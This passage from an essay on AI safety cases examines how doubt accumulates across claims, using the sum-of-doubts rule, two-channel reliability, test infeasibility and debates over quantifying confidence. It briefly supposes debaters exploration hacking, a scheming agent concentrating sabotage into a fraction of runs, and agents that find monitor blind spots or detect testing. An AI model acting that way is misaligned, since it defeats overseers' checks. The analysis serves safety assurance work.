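If any of these claims fails, the top claim loses its support. For example, the debaters might deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training could then settle on something other than an equilibrium. The proof that an equilibrium makes the agent honest would still be correct, but it would not apply to this agent. The safety case would then have no grounds for the figure ε′ or the later claims that depend on it.

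Some subclaims matter less to safety than others. Buhl and colleagues give no evidence for the claim that small changes in the judges' probabilities would not change the final answer. They expect prover-estimator debate to return no answer when this claim is false, which would make the system less useful but perhaps no less safe. Even a proof leaves some doubt, since the proof in the first version of prover-estimator debate was flawed and this safety case would have relied on it. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

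### The sum-of-doubts rule

The sketch treats each claim as true or false, although Buhl and colleagues would prefer probabilities in a real safety case. The doubt in a claim is the probability that it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the doubt in the conclusion of a valid argument is at most the sum of the doubts in its premises. Patrick Suppes proved this in 1966, and the philosopher Ernest Adams built a system of probability logic around it. This bound follows from the union bound, because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false.

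Suppose a safety case needs 20 claims to be true, and we are 99 per cent confident in each. The 1 per cent doubts add up to 20 per cent, so we can be at least 80 per cent confident in the conclusion. If the claims are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is about 82 per cent. With 100 such claims, the doubts add up to 100 per cent, and the sum no longer guarantees any confidence in the conclusion. If those claims are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is about 37 per cent.

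The guarantee can fall to zero, as it does in a raffle with 100 tickets and one winner. We can be 99 per cent confident that any given ticket will lose, but the claim that all 100 will lose is certainly false. Adams and Levine connect the rule to this puzzle, known as the lottery paradox. Adding claims also widens the range of possible probabilities. If two claims each have a probability of 99 per cent, the probability that both are true is between 98 and 99 per cent, but for 20 such claims the range is 80 to 99 per cent. Wallmann and Kleiter study this effect in more general arguments in *Degradation in Probability Logic*.

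This growth is additive, like the surveyor's error with the metre rule, but each claim in a long case must still have very little doubt. Guaranteeing 95 per cent confidence in the whole case allows each claim a doubt of only 0.25 per cent if there are 20 claims, and only 0.05 per cent if there are 100. The debate sketch has about 20 claims without subclaims, and some of these stand for whole arguments that nobody has written yet.

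A refined version of the rule gives less weight to premises that can replace each other. Suppose a conclusion needs claim A, with a doubt of 1 per cent, and at least one of claims B and C, each with a doubt of 10 per cent. The simple sum is 21 per cent. The refined rule counts B and C at half weight and gives 11 per cent, which is exact if B and C are always false together. If all three are independent, the doubt is 2 per cent.

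*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the sum of doubts to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that developers would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days, with one day for detection, five for updating the safety case and one for shutting the system down. Each of these three steps depends on evidence and on an assumption about why the evidence is relevant, which makes six components. The seventh is the assumption that the three steps are sufficient.

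Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven components to reach 95 per cent confidence in the claim, whether or not they assumed independence. They expect this to be extremely difficult to achieve, and the seven components are only a small part of the full case. They also point out that, perversely, a more thorough safety case tends to have lower calculated confidence because it usually contains more claims.

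### When one claim's error rate feeds the next

A claim about a probability can itself be uncertain. For example, we might be 95 per cent confident that the agent errs in at most 0.1 per cent of its actions. We add the 5 per cent doubt to the doubts in other claims, but the 0.1 per cent error rate becomes an input to the next claim, which can multiply it.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, and successful sabotage requires 50 bad ones. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it takes at most 10 bad actions per run on average. At most a fifth of runs can contain 50 bad actions, because a larger share would push the average above 10. If errors were independent, such runs would almost never happen. But a scheming agent could take 50 bad actions in a fifth of runs and none in the others, so a worst-case argument can use only the 20 per cent bound. If the true error rate is 0.5 per cent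 instead, the bound rises to 100 per cent and no longer rules anything out.

If several claims in a row each multiply the error rate from the previous claim, the bound grows exponentially. This would happen if each round of retraining could double the error rate left by the round before. Buhl and colleagues try to prevent this by using the same debate reward in every round. Similarly, resetting the data centre makes it harder for bad actions in one run to add to those in the next.

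### Two safeguards and a product

Every key claim in the debate case must hold, so each adds doubt. If a system has two safeguards and either is enough, small probabilities can multiply instead. Littlewood and Rushby (2011) studied this kind of argument in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

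Multiplying the failure rates of two systems underestimates how often both fail if some demands are difficult for both. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are difficult, each system independently fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000, and both fail on one in 10,000, rather than the one in a million that multiplying gives.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply two different quantities. One is p_A, the probability that the complex system A fails on a randomly chosen demand. The other is p_B, the probability that the simple system B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The probability that both fail on a given demand is at most

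p_A · p_B

A and B can both fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. The proof conservatively assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next, so with p_A and p_B known, a failure of A does not make B any more likely to be imperfect. If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the bound is their product, one in 100,000.

The product is legitimate only under certain conditions:

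- **Perfection must rule out every dangerous failure.** A proof that B meets its specification is not enough, because the specification may be wrong.
- **Perfection must be a property of the whole design.** "B works on this demand" would not do, because A and B may find the same demands difficult.
- **The probability of imperfection must be a fixed chance.** Littlewood and Rushby treat B as a random draw from the programs that its development process could have produced. Doubt about the value of p_B is a separate matter.
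- **Doubts about the two systems must be independent.** If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both.

To deal with shared doubts, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes that would make both systems fail. The bound becomes C + P_A·P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. With P_A = 0.001 and P_B = 0.01, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making both estimates ten times smaller only lowers it to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because C now makes up almost all of the total.

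A second neural network could hardly serve as B, because nobody can make a plausible case that a large network is perfect. A short, verified program that limits what leaves the data centre would be a better candidate. Assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does also covers an agent that knows B's flaw. But p_A must describe the demands that actually occur, and an agent or attacker can seek out demands on which A fails. Running the same kind of debate several times on the agent's final paper, as Buhl and colleagues propose, does not meet these conditions either, because the debates can all miss the same problems.

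### Why tests cannot show very small failure rates

A longer chain needs less doubt about each claim, and if its claims multiply errors, it also needs smaller error rates. Testing can reduce the doubt without a large increase in the number of tests. Suppose each of 100 claims states that some component fails at most once in 1,000 uses. A component that fails more often than this has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. Over 100 components, these chances add up to as much as 5, which is above 1 and so puts no useful limit on the total doubt. With 7,600 tests each, about two and a half times as many, the chance is at most 0.05 per cent per component and 5 per cent in total.

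The number of tests needed to demonstrate a failure rate grows in proportion to 1 divided by the rate. Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible for rates down to about one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, looked at the far lower rates required for software on which lives depend. At NASA, where they worked, a typical target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

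If a system fails on one ten-hour mission in a billion, the average wait for a failure is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait is still about 114 years. An AI company could run a million copies of an agent and wait just over a year, but someone would have to judge whether the results were right, and the test questions would have to resemble those in real use.

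Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. For one program from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli estimated that 17 faults had to be removed to reach the required reliability. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal operation.

Combining several less reliable programs shifts the difficulty to justifying the assumption that their errors are independent. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each is wrong on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, the probability of a wrong vote within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli allow anything from zero to about 1 per cent. Because at least two programs must be wrong together, a three-way vote has a sensitivity of 1.5, which lowers the upper limit to about 0.5 per cent. That limit is still 500,000 times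 the probability for independent errors.

Testing for independence has the same limit. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independent failures would coincide about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually coincide once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal the difference. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

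### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Most of the probabilities in a safety case have to come from judgment because tests cannot supply them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve methods for combining such judgments and finds examples in which nine of them give implausible results.

Some ways of combining confidence, such as a simple average, can hide missing evidence. Suppose a safety case covers 21 hazards, with full confidence that 20 are under control and no evidence about the last. The average confidence is 95 per cent. It can also depend on how the author divides up the hazards. Splitting each of the 20 well-supported hazards in two raises the average to 98 per cent, although the system has not changed. Adding up the doubts does not hide the missing evidence, because one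 claim with no support reduces the guarantee to zero.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the methods works in practice. Most papers offered only an example with a plausible result. One team tested its method on 31 master's students, and another asked 21 safety experts for their opinions after a presentation. The counterexamples show that a plausible example is not enough to validate a method, although they do not show that unaided judgment is more accurate. Graydon and Holloway want further validation before anyone relies on these methods to approve a critical system.

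Barrett and colleagues propose a more repeatable way to obtain the probabilities, which replaces the panel of human experts with language models. However, a panel of models has the same weakness as a vote among related models. Some risks are also hard for any panel to estimate. The cyber safety case relies on monitoring because nobody can predict new kinds of attack, but assessing the remaining doubt about the monitoring requires estimating how likely and how harmful those attacks are.

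Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a limited role for numbers. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building and assessing safety cases, reviewers first check the logic and the evidence, then look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and only then calculate confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples therefore do not apply to their method. A case with no evidence about one hazard should fail the first check, but then the reviewers catch the problem and the calculation adds no protection.

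Bloomfield and Rushby previously used the sum of doubts, or the product of the confidences if the claims were independent. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the result for the top claim is always very low and depends little on how the argument works. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the subclaims support the main claim:

- **Different kinds of evidence for the same claim.** The doubts multiply if they are independent. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code and an analysis of the code gives 90 per cent, the combined doubt is 0.5 per cent.
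- **Separate parts of a problem.** The result is an average, weighted by each part's share of the risk. If three groups of hazards carry 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk, and confidence in them is 90, 95 and 80 per cent, the overall confidence is 90.5 per cent.
- **Steps that must all succeed.** The old formulas can still be appropriate. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the cyber example of detection, revision and shutdown under this heading.

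These formulas also need care. In the example with two kinds of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence of 99.5 per cent by a 90 per cent confidence that the methods are diverse and independent enough. The result is 89.5 per cent, which is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, although adding the analysis cannot have made the program worse. The weighted average can still hide a gap, since it would fall only from 90.5 to 82.5 per cent if the hazards that carry 10 per cent of the risk had no support.

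For these reasons, the number may be more useful for comparing parts of an argument than for deciding whether to deploy a system. *Confidence Measures*, an earlier presentation of Assurance 2.0 from Rushby's research institute, SRI, recommends using probabilistic doubt to track strong and weak parts, not to make overall decisions. Barrett and colleagues found reliable numbers hard to produce, but thought that trying to produce them could improve a safety case.

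All four key claims of the debate case must hold, so the doubts about them still add up, even with the new formulas. If confidence in each claim is 95 per cent, confidence in the whole case is guaranteed to be at least 80 per cent. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the case with separate arguments, for example ones based on tests of the agent's behaviour or on an understanding of its internals. A second argument that also gives 80 per cent would raise the total to 96 per cent if the doubts were independent. If both arguments fail whenever the agent can recognize that it is being tested, the total could remain at 80 per cent.
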